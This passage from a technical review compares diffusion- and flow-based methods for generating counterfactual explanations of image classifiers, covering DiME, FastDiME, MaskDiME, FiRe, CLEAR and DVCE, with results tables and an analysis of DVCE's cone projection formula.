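| Gradient at the noisy image | 19.7% | 50.5 | 0.0454 | 0.703 |
| Gradient at the original image | 70.0% | 98.9 | 0.0624 | 0.861 |
| Guidance stops at the first flip | 97.3% | 52.0 | 0.0467 | 0.650 |
| No guidance | 8.6% | 53.2 | 0.0492 | 0.735 |
| DiME | 97.9% | 50.2 | 0.0430 | 0.924 |

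FID+ is much higher here than in the starting-step experiment because the samples are smaller, so values from the two experiments are not comparable. According to the published paper, FID+ and the pixel difference for the unguided run include images whose labels did not flip.

Guidance with gradients at the noisy image flips only 11 percentage points more labels than no guidance. This variant also omits the factor 1/√ᾱ_t, which makes its guidance up to 1.6 times weaker, but that can't explain the 78-point gap to DiME. Raising DiME's guidance strength by a factor of 1.9, from 8 to 15, increases its flip ratio by only 18 points. Most of the gap must therefore come from the classifier's inability to classify noisy images.

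The variant that computes gradients at the original image fails on 30 per cent of images and produces by far the worst ones, even though its gradients are clean. It keeps pushing the image in the same direction even when the image has already changed in that respect. If it also computes the perceptual loss at the original image, that loss has no gradient, and only the small pixel penalty limits the edit. The target classifier's gradients therefore need to be computed on a clean image that includes the edits made so far.

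Stopping at the first flip barely lowers the flip ratio, but the counterfactuals end up just across the decision boundary, with an average probability of 0.65 for the target class. Jeanneret and colleagues consider such images hard to interpret because they show features of both classes. In this experiment, stopping early also gave a larger pixel difference than continuing, even though a counterfactual is supposed to make the smallest change that flips the label. The difference may be larger because the penalties that keep the image close to the original stopped along with the classifier's guidance.

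### Guidance strength

Jeanneret and colleagues also ran DiME at each guidance strength separately. The last row gives the results of the normal procedure, which keeps the counterfactual from the lowest strength that works.

| λ_c | Flip ratio | FID+ | Mean pixel difference | Mean probability of target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80.1% | 22.93 | 0.0427 | 0.942 |
| 10 | 88.0% | 23.32 | 0.0432 | 0.959 |
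| 15 | 97.7% | 25.87 | 0.0446 | 0.981 |
| 8, then 10, then 15 | 97.9% | 22.48 | 0.0430 | 0.924 |

Using the highest strength for every image would flip almost as many labels, but with a worse FID and larger changes. The retries restrict strong guidance to the images that need it, though the classifier also remains least certain about those images. If the first attempts in the last row match the run at λ_c = 8, the images that needed a retry reached an average probability of only about 0.84.

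Stronger guidance worsened FID here but improved it in Dhariwal and Nichol's experiment. Jeanneret and colleagues can't fully explain the difference. They note that Dhariwal and Nichol generated whole images from pure noise to match a class label, while DiME edits an existing image, starting from an intermediate step, and computes its gradient differently.

They also observe that too much gradient adds noise that the denoiser can't handle and turns into visible artefacts. These artefacts "may coincide with patterns that impact the classifier response". Some of the extra flips at high strength may therefore be adversarial, as expected from the gradient shortcut. The flip ratio doesn't distinguish these from flips caused by a real smile.

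### Diversity

DiME's counterfactuals of the same portrait also vary more than those of a DiVE variant designed for greater variety, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.213 compared with 0.086. DiVE optimises eight explanations at once with a loss that rewards differences between them, while DiME relies only on random noise for variety. The noise hardly affected DiME's success rate, with flip ratios between 97.6 and 98.2 per cent over five runs.

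But DiME can score a high LPIPS distance without finding several different reasons for the classifier's decision. Two counterfactuals with the same smile and different backgrounds count as diverse, and the average includes images that failed to flip the label. In their ACE paper, Jeanneret and colleagues acknowledge that part of DiME's diversity comes from regions that should not change, such as the background. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) measured 0.2139 for DiME and 0.0395 for MaskDiME, their later version that restricts where the image may change, and they call DiME's figure an overestimate. Jeanneret and colleagues don't report the diversity of portraits denoised without guidance, which would be a useful baseline.

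### Counting changed attributes

Jeanneret and colleagues doubt the usual view that a low MNAC is a sign of a good counterfactual because little changed besides the target attribute. In CelebA, smiling correlates with high cheekbones, a slightly open mouth, rosy cheeks and several other attributes, and a classifier may have learned to use any of them. If one method shows all these dependencies and another edits only the mouth, the first gets the worse MNAC even though it reveals more about the classifier.

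An older test for such dependencies uses an artificial data set in which, for example, all men smile and no women do. A good method should then change a person's sex along with the smile. Jeanneret and colleagues consider this test too extreme because real data contain many partial correlations at once.

They propose a measure called Correlation Difference (CD). Let q be the target attribute, a any attribute, and c_qa the correlation between their labels in the data. A separate network O, the oracle, predicts the attributes of the factual image x and the counterfactual x′. Each attribute's change is

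δ_a = O_a(x′) − O_a(x)

which is 1 if the attribute appears, −1 if it disappears and 0 otherwise. The correlation between δ_q and δ_a over all successful counterfactuals is c′_qa, and the measure adds up the discrepancies:

CD = Σ_a |c_qa − c′_qa|

Using changes in labels makes the measure less sensitive to the oracle's errors. If the oracle wrongly detects earrings in both images, the error cancels. Correlations between changes are also comparable with correlations between labels, because taking the difference between the labels of two randomly chosen portraits doubles both the covariance and the variances, which leaves the correlation the same.

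For smiles, DiME's results differed from the data's correlations by a total of 2.30 over 40 attributes, and those of the 100-step version of DiVE by 2.36, or about 0.06 per attribute for each method. (The published paper gives 2.33 for DiVE, and the ACE paper gives 2.34.) On MNAC, DiME led 100-step DiVE by about 20 per cent, but Jeanneret and colleagues conclude that this lead gave a misleading impression of DiME's superiority.

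CD compares the edits with the data, not with the features the target classifier uses. Lipstick, for example, correlates with smiling in CelebA. If the classifier uses only the mouth's shape, a faithful counterfactual doesn't change the lipstick, and CD penalises it for that. The oracle was also trained on CelebA, so it may predict high cheekbones from a smile and register two changes where there was one.

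The denoiser also strongly affects CD. When Jeanneret and colleagues denoised ACE's attacked images again, CD fell from 3.05 to 1.68, while MNAC barely changed, from 3.48 to 3.43. They take this as evidence that the generative model captures the dependencies between attributes. By the same reasoning, a low CD may reflect the denoiser more than the classifier. Guo and colleagues use CD to check that edits remain plausible given the correlations in the training data, which seems the safer interpretation.

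Individual counterfactuals can still suggest what the classifier uses. When Jeanneret and colleagues changed the label from "male" to "female", DiME added lipstick and heavy make-up. In two examples, removing make-up was enough to change the label from "female" to "male". The researchers suspect that the classifier relies mainly on make-up to recognise women. Photographs of the same person with and without make-up would test this, as their later photographs tested the role of cheekbones in recognising smiles.

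### Other images and requirements

DiME's settings don't transfer well to other data. On CelebA-HQ, the default settings flipped only 41 per cent of labels, and Jeanneret and colleagues had to increase the guidance strength to reach 97 per cent. On driving scenes, they got better images by starting at step 45 instead of 60, but couldn't flip more than 90.5 per cent of labels.

On ImageNet, Guo and colleagues list a flip ratio of zero for DiME on three pairs of animal classes, a figure taken from an earlier comparison. ACE flipped between 47 and 97 per cent of labels on the same pairs. Poor tuning may have contributed to DiME's failure, as it did on CelebA-HQ, but its FID values of 223 to 323 show that its images had also become unrealistic.

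In *Counterfactual Explanations for Plant Disease Classification*, Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues applied DiME to photographs of diseased plants, with a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion as the denoiser. They measured the share of counterfactuals that still showed the same species. On photographs taken under controlled conditions, this share fell by 7.1 percentage points, compared with 60 to 65 points for VAE-based methods. On photographs taken in the wild, it fell by 16.6 to 18.6 points, and the images were visibly worse.

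DiME requires the gradients of the target classifier, so it cannot explain a system that returns only its predictions. It also requires a diffusion model trained on similar images, though these images don't need labels. A hospital could explain its existing pneumonia classifier without retraining it if it had enough X-rays to train the diffusion model. Jeanneret and colleagues count this need for access to training data as a limitation, particularly where the data are sensitive.

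Removing the noise also doesn't make an ordinary classifier's gradient reliable. Weng and colleagues found that counterfactual methods depend heavily on how robust the classifier is to generated images that differ from its training data. They attribute most failures to the classifier's prediction flipping too early on such images, after which guidance stops. A robust classifier would give more informative gradients, but they recommend one mainly for generating images, because an explanation method has to work for any classifier.

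## Faster and more local versions of clean-image guidance

DiME makes about 1,830 denoiser calls per counterfactual, almost all of them to produce clean images that it uses only once. It also guides every pixel, so its edits can spread over the whole picture. Researchers at the Technical University of Denmark address both problems in FastDiME (2023), MaskDiME (February 2026) and FiRe (August 2026). All three methods still compute the target classifier's gradient on a clean image, but they obtain that image with less computation and copy much of the final picture from the factual image.

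### FastDiME's clean estimate

In FastDiME, Weng and colleagues replace DiME's regenerated image with the one-step clean estimate. The denoiser already predicts the noise in x_t to take the next denoising step, and the same prediction yields the estimate. A counterfactual that starts at step 60 therefore needs only 60 denoiser calls in principle, about 30 times fewer than DiME. The measured gain is smaller, presumably because the classifier and the perceptual network also take time. On the 1,000 portraits that took DiME more than 12 hours, FastDiME took 36 minutes without its mask, the 20-fold speed-up that the paper claims, and 46 minutes with it, a 16-fold speed-up. Memory use stayed at about 1.6 gigabytes.

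FastDiME keeps DiME's gradient shortcut, although a one-step estimate makes the exact gradient practical to compute, because the chain rule then passes through the denoiser once instead of up to 59 times. GMD, an earlier guidance method that backpropagates through the denoiser in this way, took 1 hour 46 minutes and 4.2 gigabytes in the same test. FastDiME is faster, but like DiME it leaves the off-manifold part of the classifier's gradient for later denoising steps to remove.

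### Blur and its effect on the gradient

Weng and colleagues expect the one-step estimate to give a less noisy gradient, as in their two-dimensional example, because it averages over all the images that DiME could regenerate from x_t. But the gradient at an average image is not necessarily the average of the gradients at the individual images.

The earlier example with horses at −1 and zebras at +1 shows the difference. With equal numbers of each and a perfect denoiser, the one-step estimate is

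x̂_0 = tanh(√ᾱ_t x_t / (1−ᾱ_t))

At roughly DiME's starting noise level, ᾱ_t = 0.396, a noisy image at x_t = 0.3 gives an estimate of 0.30, where no real image lies. Full regeneration from the same point would produce a zebra 65 per cent of the time and a horse otherwise. DiME thus gives the classifier a realistic animal that may be of the wrong kind, while FastDiME gives it a blend of the two, to which a classifier trained on photographs may respond unpredictably. The problem fades as the noise falls. At ᾱ_t = 0.9, around step 20 of DiME's schedule, the same x_t gives an estimate of 0.99.

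Experiments give conflicting results on how much the blur matters. Weng and colleagues report that FastDiME has an FID of 4.18 for smiles on CelebA, compared with 3.17 for DiME, and a slightly higher flip ratio (99.0 against 97.2 per cent). When Guo and colleagues put the one-step estimate into DiME and changed nothing else, FID rose to 95.76 and the flip ratio fell to 55.2 per cent. FastDiME's results were obtained with its mask, but the mask is unlikely to explain the gap, because Guo and colleagues observe that this kind of mask hardly changes where the updates fall. A difference in implementation may be responsible, but neither group identifies one.

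### A mask from pixel differences

At every step, FastDiME computes a mask covering the pixels where the clean estimate differs most from the factual image, plus a small margin around them. Guided denoising continues as usual inside the mask. Outside it, FastDiME replaces the noisy image with the factual image noised to the current level, and replaces the clean estimate with the factual image itself.

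ACE applies its mask only after the attack has finished, so its repainting stage can undo the change of label. FastDiME continues the guidance after each masking step, which can compensate for what the mask removed. It starts masking halfway through denoising because earlier estimates are blurry and differ from the sharp photograph almost everywhere. On CelebA smiles, FastDiME preserved the person's identity in 99.8% of cases, compared with 98.3% for DiME, and changed 3.12 attributes on average, compared with 3.72.

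### Testing classifiers for shortcuts

Weng and colleagues built FastDiME mainly to test classifiers for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but aren't part of the class. A heart disease classifier may rely on pacemakers, because many treated patients have one. An ordinary counterfactual might both remove the pacemaker and shrink the heart, so we couldn't tell which change affected the prediction.

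To test whether a classifier relies on pacemakers in X-rays, FastDiME uses a second classifier that detects them. This detector guides FastDiME to add or remove a pacemaker while the rest of the X-ray stays the same. The classifier being tested then scores the X-ray before and after the edit. If its prediction changes a lot, it probably relies on the pacemaker.

To check the test, Weng and colleagues trained classifiers with a known degree of bias. The shortcut appeared in 100, 75 or 50 per cent (balanced) of the positive training examples. The table gives the average absolute change in the classifier's confidence when FastDiME flipped the shortcut.

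| Task | Shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The test ranks the classifiers correctly in all four cases. But the predictions of the classifiers trained on balanced data also changed, by 0.03 to 0.14, although the shortcut had not helped them in training. The edits probably altered other features as well. A hospital that measured a change of 0.15 for its own classifier would need a balanced classifier for comparison to tell whether its classifier relied slightly on the shortcut or the change was a side effect of the editing.

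Adding and removing a shortcut can also change a classifier's confidence by different amounts. Adding a chest drain raised the most biased collapsed-lung classifier's confidence by 0.22 on average, while removing one lowered it by only 0.04. Some removals may have left traces of the drain.

The pacemaker detector must not rely on shortcuts, because a detector that used signs of heart disease would make FastDiME edit those signs too. For the medical data, Weng and colleagues trained their detectors only on patients with the disease, so the detectors could not use its presence to predict the device. To run the test, someone must also suspect a particular shortcut and label enough examples of it.

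### MaskDiME

Guo and colleagues keep the one-step estimate but choose the editable pixels by the classifier's gradient instead of by how much they have already changed. MaskDiME starts in the same way as DiME, and each step then runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the classification loss at the current clean image, take absolute values and average them over the colour channels. This gives one number per pixel.
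2. Make a mask for the noisy image from the pixels with the highest values, 5 per cent of them for smiles and 10 per cent for age and the other tasks.
3. Make a smaller mask for the clean image from the top half of those pixels (the top quarter on CelebA-HQ). Enlarge both masks slightly.
4. Take a guided denoising step inside the larger mask. Outside it, use the factual image noised to the new level.
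5. Compute the one-step clean estimate. Keep it inside the smaller mask and use the factual image everywhere else.

Five per cent of a 128 by 128 portrait is about 820 pixels before the enlargement. Step 4 resets everything outside the current mask, so an edit disappears if its pixels later drop out of the mask. In the finished image, every pixel outside the last mask is identical to the original.

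The second mask solves a problem with using the same mask for both images. As the clean image approaches the target class, the classifier's gradient weakens, and the penalties that pull the image back towards the factual image outweigh it. The smaller mask puts more of the factual image back into the image the classifier receives, which presumably keeps the gradient strong for longer.

MaskDiME also multiplies DiME's guidance by a factor s, which is 8 on CelebA. Without a mask, this stronger guidance flipped every smile label but gave an FID of 15.94 and changed 5.71 attributes per face. A fixed mask lowered FID to 4.21, and the adaptive masks lowered it to 0.71. Confining the edit thus allows guidance that would otherwise damage the image.

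Guo and colleagues report that MaskDiME's inference is over 30 times faster than DiME's on 1,000 CelebA portraits, using one graphics card. It is 2.5 times faster than FastDiME's. They attribute the gain to the one-step estimate and the stronger guidance, which reduces the number of retries.

MaskDiME was tested on five data sets: CelebA, CelebA-HQ, the driving scenes of BDD100K and BDD-OIA, and three pairs of ImageNet classes. Each cell in the table gives the flip ratio, then the FID computed against a separate set of photographs, which limits the advantage of copied pixels.

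| Data set and task | DiME | ACE (absolute differences) | MaskDiME |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smile | 97.2%, 4.89 | 97.6%, 3.97 | 100%, 3.29 |
| CelebA-HQ, smile | 97.0%, 27.7 | 95.0%, 20.2 | 99.4%, 18.1 |
| BDD100K, forward or slow down | 90.5%, 11.40 | 99.9%, 6.25 | 100%, 7.85 |
| BDD-OIA, forward or slow down | 91.7%, 26.06 | 99.9%, 22.13 | 100%, 23.38 |
| ImageNet, sorrel horse or zebra | 0%, 243.2 | 47.0%, 122.7 | 99.7%, 39.7 |

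(The flip ratio for ACE on CelebA comes from Weng and colleagues' own run and is lower than the 99.86 per cent in the ACE paper.)

MaskDiME flips the most labels in every row, though ACE's driving scenes are more realistic by this measure. The largest improvement is on ImageNet, where FastDiME flipped the labels of only 14 per cent of the horses and zebras. RCSB, which restricts the edit to a fixed region, produced more realistic horses and zebras than MaskDiME, with an FID of 16.2, but flipped fewer labels (94.7 per cent). Guo and colleagues warn that classifier gradients on ImageNet are noisy and can put the mask in the wrong place.

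### FiRe

DiME, FastDiME and MaskDiME update the image once at each noise level as the noise decreases. Because early and late edits both have drawbacks, Zeng and colleagues instead hold the noise level fixed and update the same noisy image up to 15 times.

FiRe builds on flow matching, a relative of diffusion that mixes image and noise along a straight line:

z_t = (1−t) x + t ε

FiRe fixes t at 0.4, which gives the noisy image 0.6 x + 0.4 ε. The image is then 1.5 times as strong as the noise, compared with about 0.8 times at DiME's usual starting step. FiRe cleans the noisy image with Pixel Mean Flow, a network trained to denoise an image in a single step. The output is meant to be one finished image instead of the average of many, which should avoid the blur of the one-step estimate.

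Each refinement goes through five stages:

1. Find the pixels to which the target class's score is most sensitive, averaging the gradient over 20 slightly noised copies of the clean image. Keep the largest connected patch among them and enlarge it a little.
2. Add this patch to a hard mask that contains the patches from all earlier refinements.
3. Carry the gradient of the loss back through Pixel Mean Flow to the noisy image, and update that image inside the hard mask. Reset the rest to the noisy image from the start.
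4. Predict a new clean image and blend it with the factual one, using only the current patch, with softened edges.
5. Stop if the target class's probability has reached 0.85.

The hard mask can grow but never shrinks, because a region that dropped out would lose the changes built up there. The soft mask controls which changes are visible. In stage 3, FiRe also differentiates through its clean-image network instead of using DiME's shortcut, so the network's response can weaken changes that it would remove as noise.

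The size of each update depends on progress. If p is the target class's current probability and k counts the refinements from zero, the step size after the first update is

η_k = η · (k/14) · max(0, (0.85 − p)/0.85)

An image close to the threshold gets a small push, and one that still hasn't crossed it after smaller pushes gets larger ones. More than 99 per cent of successful counterfactuals took ten refinements or fewer.

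FiRe generated 1,000 smile counterfactuals in 6.37 minutes, about three times faster than MaskDiME and with an eighth of the arithmetic. But it needs its own Pixel Mean Flow network for each data set, whereas MaskDiME can reuse DiME's denoiser. Training the network for CelebA took 20.4 hours on four graphics cards. At these speeds, FiRe would have to explain roughly 100,000 portraits before the time saved equalled the training time.

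On CelebA smiles, FiRe flipped every label and changed 1.71 attributes on average, compared with 2.78 for MaskDiME. Their FIDs were almost the same, at 0.69 and 0.71. When the task was to remove pacemakers from 512 by 512 pixel chest X-rays, FiRe reached an FID of 17.4, compared with 22.0 for MaskDiME and 51.7 for DiME. Zeng and colleagues also added FiRe's components one at a time on CelebA-HQ smiles, which shows where the improvement comes from.

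| Version | Flip ratio | FID | FID against separate photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guided update | 41.6% | 27.36 | 38.5 |
| 15 updates, falling noise | 90.3% | 31.49 | 42.2 |
| 15 updates, fixed noise | 95.2% | 19.13 | 30.2 |
| Fixed noise, MaskDiME-style mask | 93.7% | 9.41 | 25.8 |
| Fixed noise, FiRe's masks | 99.9% | 3.97 | 24.3 |
| With adaptive step size | 99.9% | 3.47 | 22.9 |
| With early stopping (full method) | 99.9% | 1.98 | 17.9 |

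FiRe's masks improve ordinary FID the most, by 15.2 points, compared with 12.4 for fixing the noise level. When FID is computed against separate photographs, the masks improve it by only 5.9 points, while fixing the noise level improves it by 12.0. Much of the masks' apparent gain in realism therefore comes from copying the original pixels.

### What a mask can hide

A mask suits a classifier that relies on a small visible feature, such as a mouth or a pacemaker. Suppose instead that the classifier responds to the average brightness of the picture and would change its label if every pixel were 2 levels brighter, on a scale from 0 to 255. If a mask exposes only 5 per cent of the pixels, each of them has to become 40 levels brighter to have the same effect. The resulting bright patch flips the label and suggests that something in that spot matters, although its position would be arbitrary because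 the gradient is the same at every pixel.

When a classifier uses features that lie far apart, FiRe can miss some of them because it keeps only the largest connected patch in each refinement. For example, a pneumonia classifier might use both the lungs and a hospital's text marker in the corner. If changing the lungs is enough to flip the label, FiRe's counterfactual may leave the marker untouched, and a doctor wouldn't see that the classifier uses it. MaskDiME can include both regions because it takes the highest gradients wherever they are.

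Users also choose how local the explanation will be before they know what the classifier uses. FiRe exposes 5 per cent of the pixels for smiles, 12 per cent for age and 20 per cent for pacemakers. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this choice matters for a method with a similar mask. The method flipped 88.0 per cent of smile labels when the mask selected 3 per cent of the pixels, and 99.6 per cent when it selected 5 per cent. A low flip ratio can be a sign that the mask is too small, but a mask with a high flip ratio may still leave out pixels the classifier uses.

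MaskDiME, FiRe and CLEAR copy the pixels outside the mask from the original image, so an unchanged background doesn't show that the method chose the mask well. The CLEAR paper acknowledges this about its own preservation scores. MaskDiME's edits agree with a saliency map of the classifier, which Guo and colleagues present as a strength. But both come from the classifier's gradient, so they would tend to agree even where that gradient is misleading.

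Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, tested several methods on a diffuse feature. In their artificial Square data set, the class depends on the brightness of a small square, but the brightness of the whole background matches the class in 98 per cent of training images. They counted a flip only if a second classifier, trained from scratch to imitate the first, agreed. On an ordinary network, FastDiME succeeded in 6.5 per cent of cases, DiME in 6.0 per cent and ACE in none. DiME has no mask, so masking can't be the main reason for these failures. They attribute the failures to the irregular gradients of ordinary classifiers, which make it hard to find changes that cover many pixels. They didn't test MaskDiME or FiRe.

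### Flow matching and edited embeddings

*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses only the classifier's predicted labels, not its gradient. It trains a flow-matching network on the compressed codes of a VAE or GAN to turn noise into codes of images with a given label. To make a counterfactual, it runs the flow part of the way backwards under the current label, which removes some class information, and then forwards under the target label. It repeats this until the classifier's prediction changes. Optional further rounds move the image past the decision boundary to make it more typical of the target class. For faces, training took 120 epochs on 20,000 generated images. A new target classifier needs a new flow network because its labels differ. When CLIP, an image-text model, was used in place of a human annotator, 99.3 per cent of faces received the intended label after 20 rounds.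 But the network learns every difference between images with the two labels, including features that the classifier ignores. Cao and colleagues also warn that training takes much more computation when the codes are large, as in diffusion models.

CLEAR also applies flow matching to compressed images, using pretrained networks without further training, but it still computes the classifier's gradient at each of its 20 steps. It compares the direction of the classifier's push with the direction in which the flow is moving the image. If the two conflict, it weakens the part of the push that opposes the flow, more strongly when the conflict is greater, and leaves the part at right angles to the flow unchanged. On CelebA-HQ smiles, CLEAR flipped 99.6 per cent of labels with an FID of 2.18. Removing the opposing part lowered the flip ratio to 95.6 per cent, while keeping all of it raised FID to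 4.47. Zeng and colleagues measured CLEAR as 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME and 58 times faster than DiME, but did not compare it with FiRe.

Bender and Morik's disentangled diffusion autoencoder (DiDAE) edits an embedding, the list of numbers with which a pretrained model such as CLIP describes an image. They keep this model frozen and train only a diffusion decoder that turns embeddings back into images, with DDIM inversion supplying the details that the embedding leaves out. They then fit a linear classifier with weights w to imitate the target classifier on the embeddings z. For a chosen direction v in the embedding space, such as one associated with hair colour, the edited embedding is

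z′ = z − 2 (w·z / w·v) v

DiDAE reverses the sign of the linear classifier's score, w·z, in one calculation, and each direction gives a different counterfactual. On the Square data, it produced about 64 images per second, against 2.95 for FastDiME and 0.02 for DiME. On a hair-colour task with portraits, 42 per cent of its counterfactuals passed the test with the second classifier, compared with 12 per cent for FastDiME and 92 per cent for SCE, a much slower method that uses gradients. Because DiDAE takes its edits from a linear copy of the target classifier, it can miss features that the target classifier uses but the embedding leaves out.

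## Projecting gradients with a robust classifier

DVCE gives the target classifier the one-step clean estimate, as FastDiME later did. This alone was not enough on ImageNet, so Augustin and colleagues take part of the guidance from a robust classifier, which is trained to resist adversarial examples. The resulting counterfactuals show clear features of the target class, but some of these features may come from the robust classifier instead of the target classifier.

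### Ordinary gradients on a clean image

Augustin and colleagues demonstrate the problem on Swin, one of the accurate modern networks that Väth and colleagues also tested. They guided a photograph of a ladybird towards "weevil" and one of a ringlet butterfly towards "monarch", using only Swin's gradient at the clean estimate. Swin assigned the first result a probability of 0.99 for "weevil" and the second 0.47 for "monarch", but neither image had visibly changed much. The weevil image is in effect an adversarial example that survived denoising. In the conference version of the paper, they report that averaging the gradient over several slightly altered copies of the image does not solve the problem.

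The clean estimate removes the noise that an ordinary classifier can't handle, but the classifier remains sensitive to faint patterns. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) demonstrates this sensitivity without a denoiser, in an attack on an ordinary network that quickly reached very high confidence in the target class but added only high-frequency noise to the image. The paper concludes that robustness is necessary for visual counterfactuals made directly in pixel space.

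DVCE's denoiser can let such patterns through, even though DVCE, unlike DiME, carries the gradient back through it. In the earlier Gaussian example, this step removes the part of the gradient that points off the manifold, but that example assumed a perfect denoiser. Even a perfect denoiser would let through faint changes that resemble natural variation. The difficulty also depends on the data, since DiME succeeds with an ordinary network on portraits but not on ImageNet.

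Making a classifier robust involves repeatedly finding small changes to the training images that worsen its predictions, then training it on the changed images. Faint patterns then have little effect on its output, so its gradient follows larger, visible features. DVCE's usual robust classifier is a ResNet-50, a standard recognition network, fine-tuned to resist small changes under three measures of size. Robust training lowers accuracy. Väth and colleagues list 57.9 per cent for this network on ImageNet, compared with 87.8 for ConvNeXt and 87.3 for Swin, so a method that could explain only robust classifiers would leave out the most accurate ones.

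### The normalised update

DVCE noises the factual image to step 100 of 200, then repeats four operations until no noise is left:

1. Compute the one-step clean estimate.
2. Compute two gradients with respect to the noisy image x_t: g_c, for the target class's log-probability, and g_d, for the sum of absolute pixel differences between the clean estimate and the factual image.
3. Scale both gradients to length 1 and combine them into g = 0.1 · g_c/‖g_c‖ − 0.15 · g_d/‖g_d‖.
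4. Draw x_{t−1} from a Gaussian with the usual covariance Σ and the shifted mean μ + Σ ‖μ‖ g.

If the target classifier isn't robust, the cone projection described below supplies g_c.

Gradients vary greatly in length between images and classifiers, so a fixed weight on the raw gradient can be far too strong for one image and too weak for another. Augustin and colleagues show this with Blended Diffusion, an image-editing method that they adapted to make counterfactuals. They used it to change a photograph of a keeshond into a chow, another dog breed, and the probability of "chow" ranged from 0.07 to 0.99 across six settings. DVCE reached 1.00 with the weights 0.1 and 0.15, which it uses for every image and classifier. The factor ‖μ‖, the length of the mean that the denoiser predicts, keeps the guidance in proportion to the image.

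The distance penalty has the larger weight, which might seem to prevent any change at all. But the gradient of an absolute difference has the same size at every pixel value that differs from the original, while the classifier's gradient can concentrate on a few. Ignore the denoiser's effect on the gradients, and suppose that the classifier's gradient is spread evenly over a fraction f of the pixel values. It outweighs the penalty there if

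0.1/√f > 0.15

or f < 0.44. DVCE therefore favours changes that the classifier wants in a limited part of the picture, and the penalty suppresses weak changes elsewhere.

Scaling also discards the information in the gradient's magnitude. DVCE scales even a shrinking gradient back to full length, so its guidance, like DiME's, continues long after the label has flipped. This helps explain DVCE's high confidence, but it works against finding the smallest sufficient change. Scaling also gives an untrained network's gradient as much influence as an accurate network's. And the scaled gradient is no longer the gradient of a log-probability, so the derivation of classifier guidance from Bayes' rule applies only loosely. Augustin and colleagues warn that replacing a guided step with a shifted Gaussian assumes low curvature, which is hard to verify once guidance contains several terms.

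Starting at step 100 keeps much less of the factual image than DiME's start at step 60. If the schedule has the same shape as Ho's, the image's coefficient is 0.28 instead of 0.63. Augustin and colleagues compared starts at steps 50, 100 and 150 on four images, using Swin with the cone projection. When they changed a Siamese cat into an Egyptian cat, confidence was 0.76 from step 50 and 0.99 from steps 100 and 150. They judged by eye that step 100 best balanced keeping the original image and showing the new class.

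### The cone projection

Let v be the target classifier's gradient, w the robust classifier's gradient and θ the angle between them. Both are gradients of the target class's log-probability at the clean estimate. The cone contains every direction within 30° of v. If w already lies inside it, DVCE uses w unchanged. Otherwise it finds the direction on the edge of the cone nearest to w and projects w onto it:

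u = cos 30° · v/‖v‖ + sin 30° · w⊥/‖w⊥‖

P(w) = (u·w) u

Here w⊥ is what remains of w after subtracting its component along v, and u has length 1.

If v = (1, 0) and w = (1, √3), the angle between them is 60°. The part of w perpendicular to v is w⊥ = (0, √3), so u = (0.87, 0.5). The dot product u·w is 1.73, and the projected gradient is (1.5, 0.87). DVCE then scales it to length 1, which gives u again.

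Augustin and colleagues state that if the cone's angle is below 90°, a small enough step along the projected gradient always raises the target classifier's log-probability. This is true of a step along u, whose component along v is always 0.87. But the formula multiplies u by u·w, which equals ‖w‖ cos(θ − 30°) and is negative when θ exceeds 120°. The table applies the printed formula to robust gradients of length 2 at different angles from v = (1, 0).

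| Angle θ | Robust gradient w | Projected gradient | Scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | (1.88, 0.68) | (1.88, 0.68) | (0.94, 0.34) |
| 60° | (1.00, 1.73) | (1.50, 0.87) | (0.87, 0.50) |
| 90° | (0, 2.00) | (0.87, 0.50) | (0.87, 0.50) |
| 120° | (−1.00, 1.73) | (0, 0) | undefined |
| 150° | (−1.73, 1.00) | (−0.87, −0.50) | (−0.87, −0.50) |

At 150° the result points away from the target class, and DVCE then scales it to full strength. When θ is above 120°, the nearest point of the cone is actually its tip, the zero vector. Using u itself for every angle above 30° would avoid the error, except when the gradients are exactly opposed and w⊥ is zero. Between 30° and 120° this would change nothing, because DVCE discards the length.

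The error probably has little practical effect. Two random directions in a space of 196,608 pixel values are almost always between 89° and 91° apart, and nearly perpendicular gradients are harmless because u·w is then positive and about half the length of w. An angle above 120° would require the two classifiers to disagree systematically about the same class.

Since ordinary gradients are so noisy, the angle between the target and robust gradients probably usually lies between 30° and 120°. DVCE then works on the edge of the cone, where the scaled gradient has components of 0.87 along the target gradient and 0.5 along the part of the robust gradient perpendicular to it. If the two gradients are nearly perpendicular, that part is practically the whole robust gradient. To a first approximation, a small step in the combined direction raises the target classifier's log-probability 87 per cent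 as fast as an equal step along its own gradient. The proportions are the same at 60° and 110°, so the robust classifier's share doesn't depend on how strongly the two classifiers disagree within this range.

### Comparison with two other methods

Augustin and colleagues compared DVCE with Blended Diffusion and with SVCE, an earlier method from the same group. SVCE changes the pixels directly, without a diffusion model, to raise the target class's probability within a fixed distance of the original. Because SVCE needs a robust classifier, they applied all three methods to the robust ResNet-50 and ran DVCE without its cone projection. The experiment therefore tests DVCE's normalised update and its denoiser, but not the projection.

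FID is usually biased towards copied images, so they split the ImageNet classes into two sets to avoid this. Each counterfactual moved an image from a class in one set to a related class in the other, and they used FID to compare the results with training photographs from the second set. The original images scored 41.5, so returning them unchanged would give a poor result.

| Method | Total absolute change | Euclidean change | LPIPS | Mean confidence | FID |
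|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 12,799 | 48 | 0.35 | 0.932 | 17.6 |
| SVCE | 5,139 | 26 | 0.20 | 0.945 | 25.6 |
| Blended Diffusion | 35,678 | 108 | 0.58 | 0.825 | 27.9 |

DVCE has the best FID by a wide margin, but SVCE stays closer to the original on every measure and is slightly more confident. DVCE's absolute change is about 2.5 times as large as SVCE's. Augustin and colleagues ran SVCE at the largest distance limit they considered, because this gave the highest confidence. A smaller limit might have reduced its artefacts, so the gap in FID partly reflects this choice. They used one setting of Blended Diffusion for all images, although its results depend heavily on tuning for each image.

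In a separate study, 20 volunteers saw original photographs next to the three methods' counterfactuals in random order. They were researchers in machine learning and related fields, but none worked on visual counterfactuals. For each image they could tick any of three properties, and the table gives the percentages.

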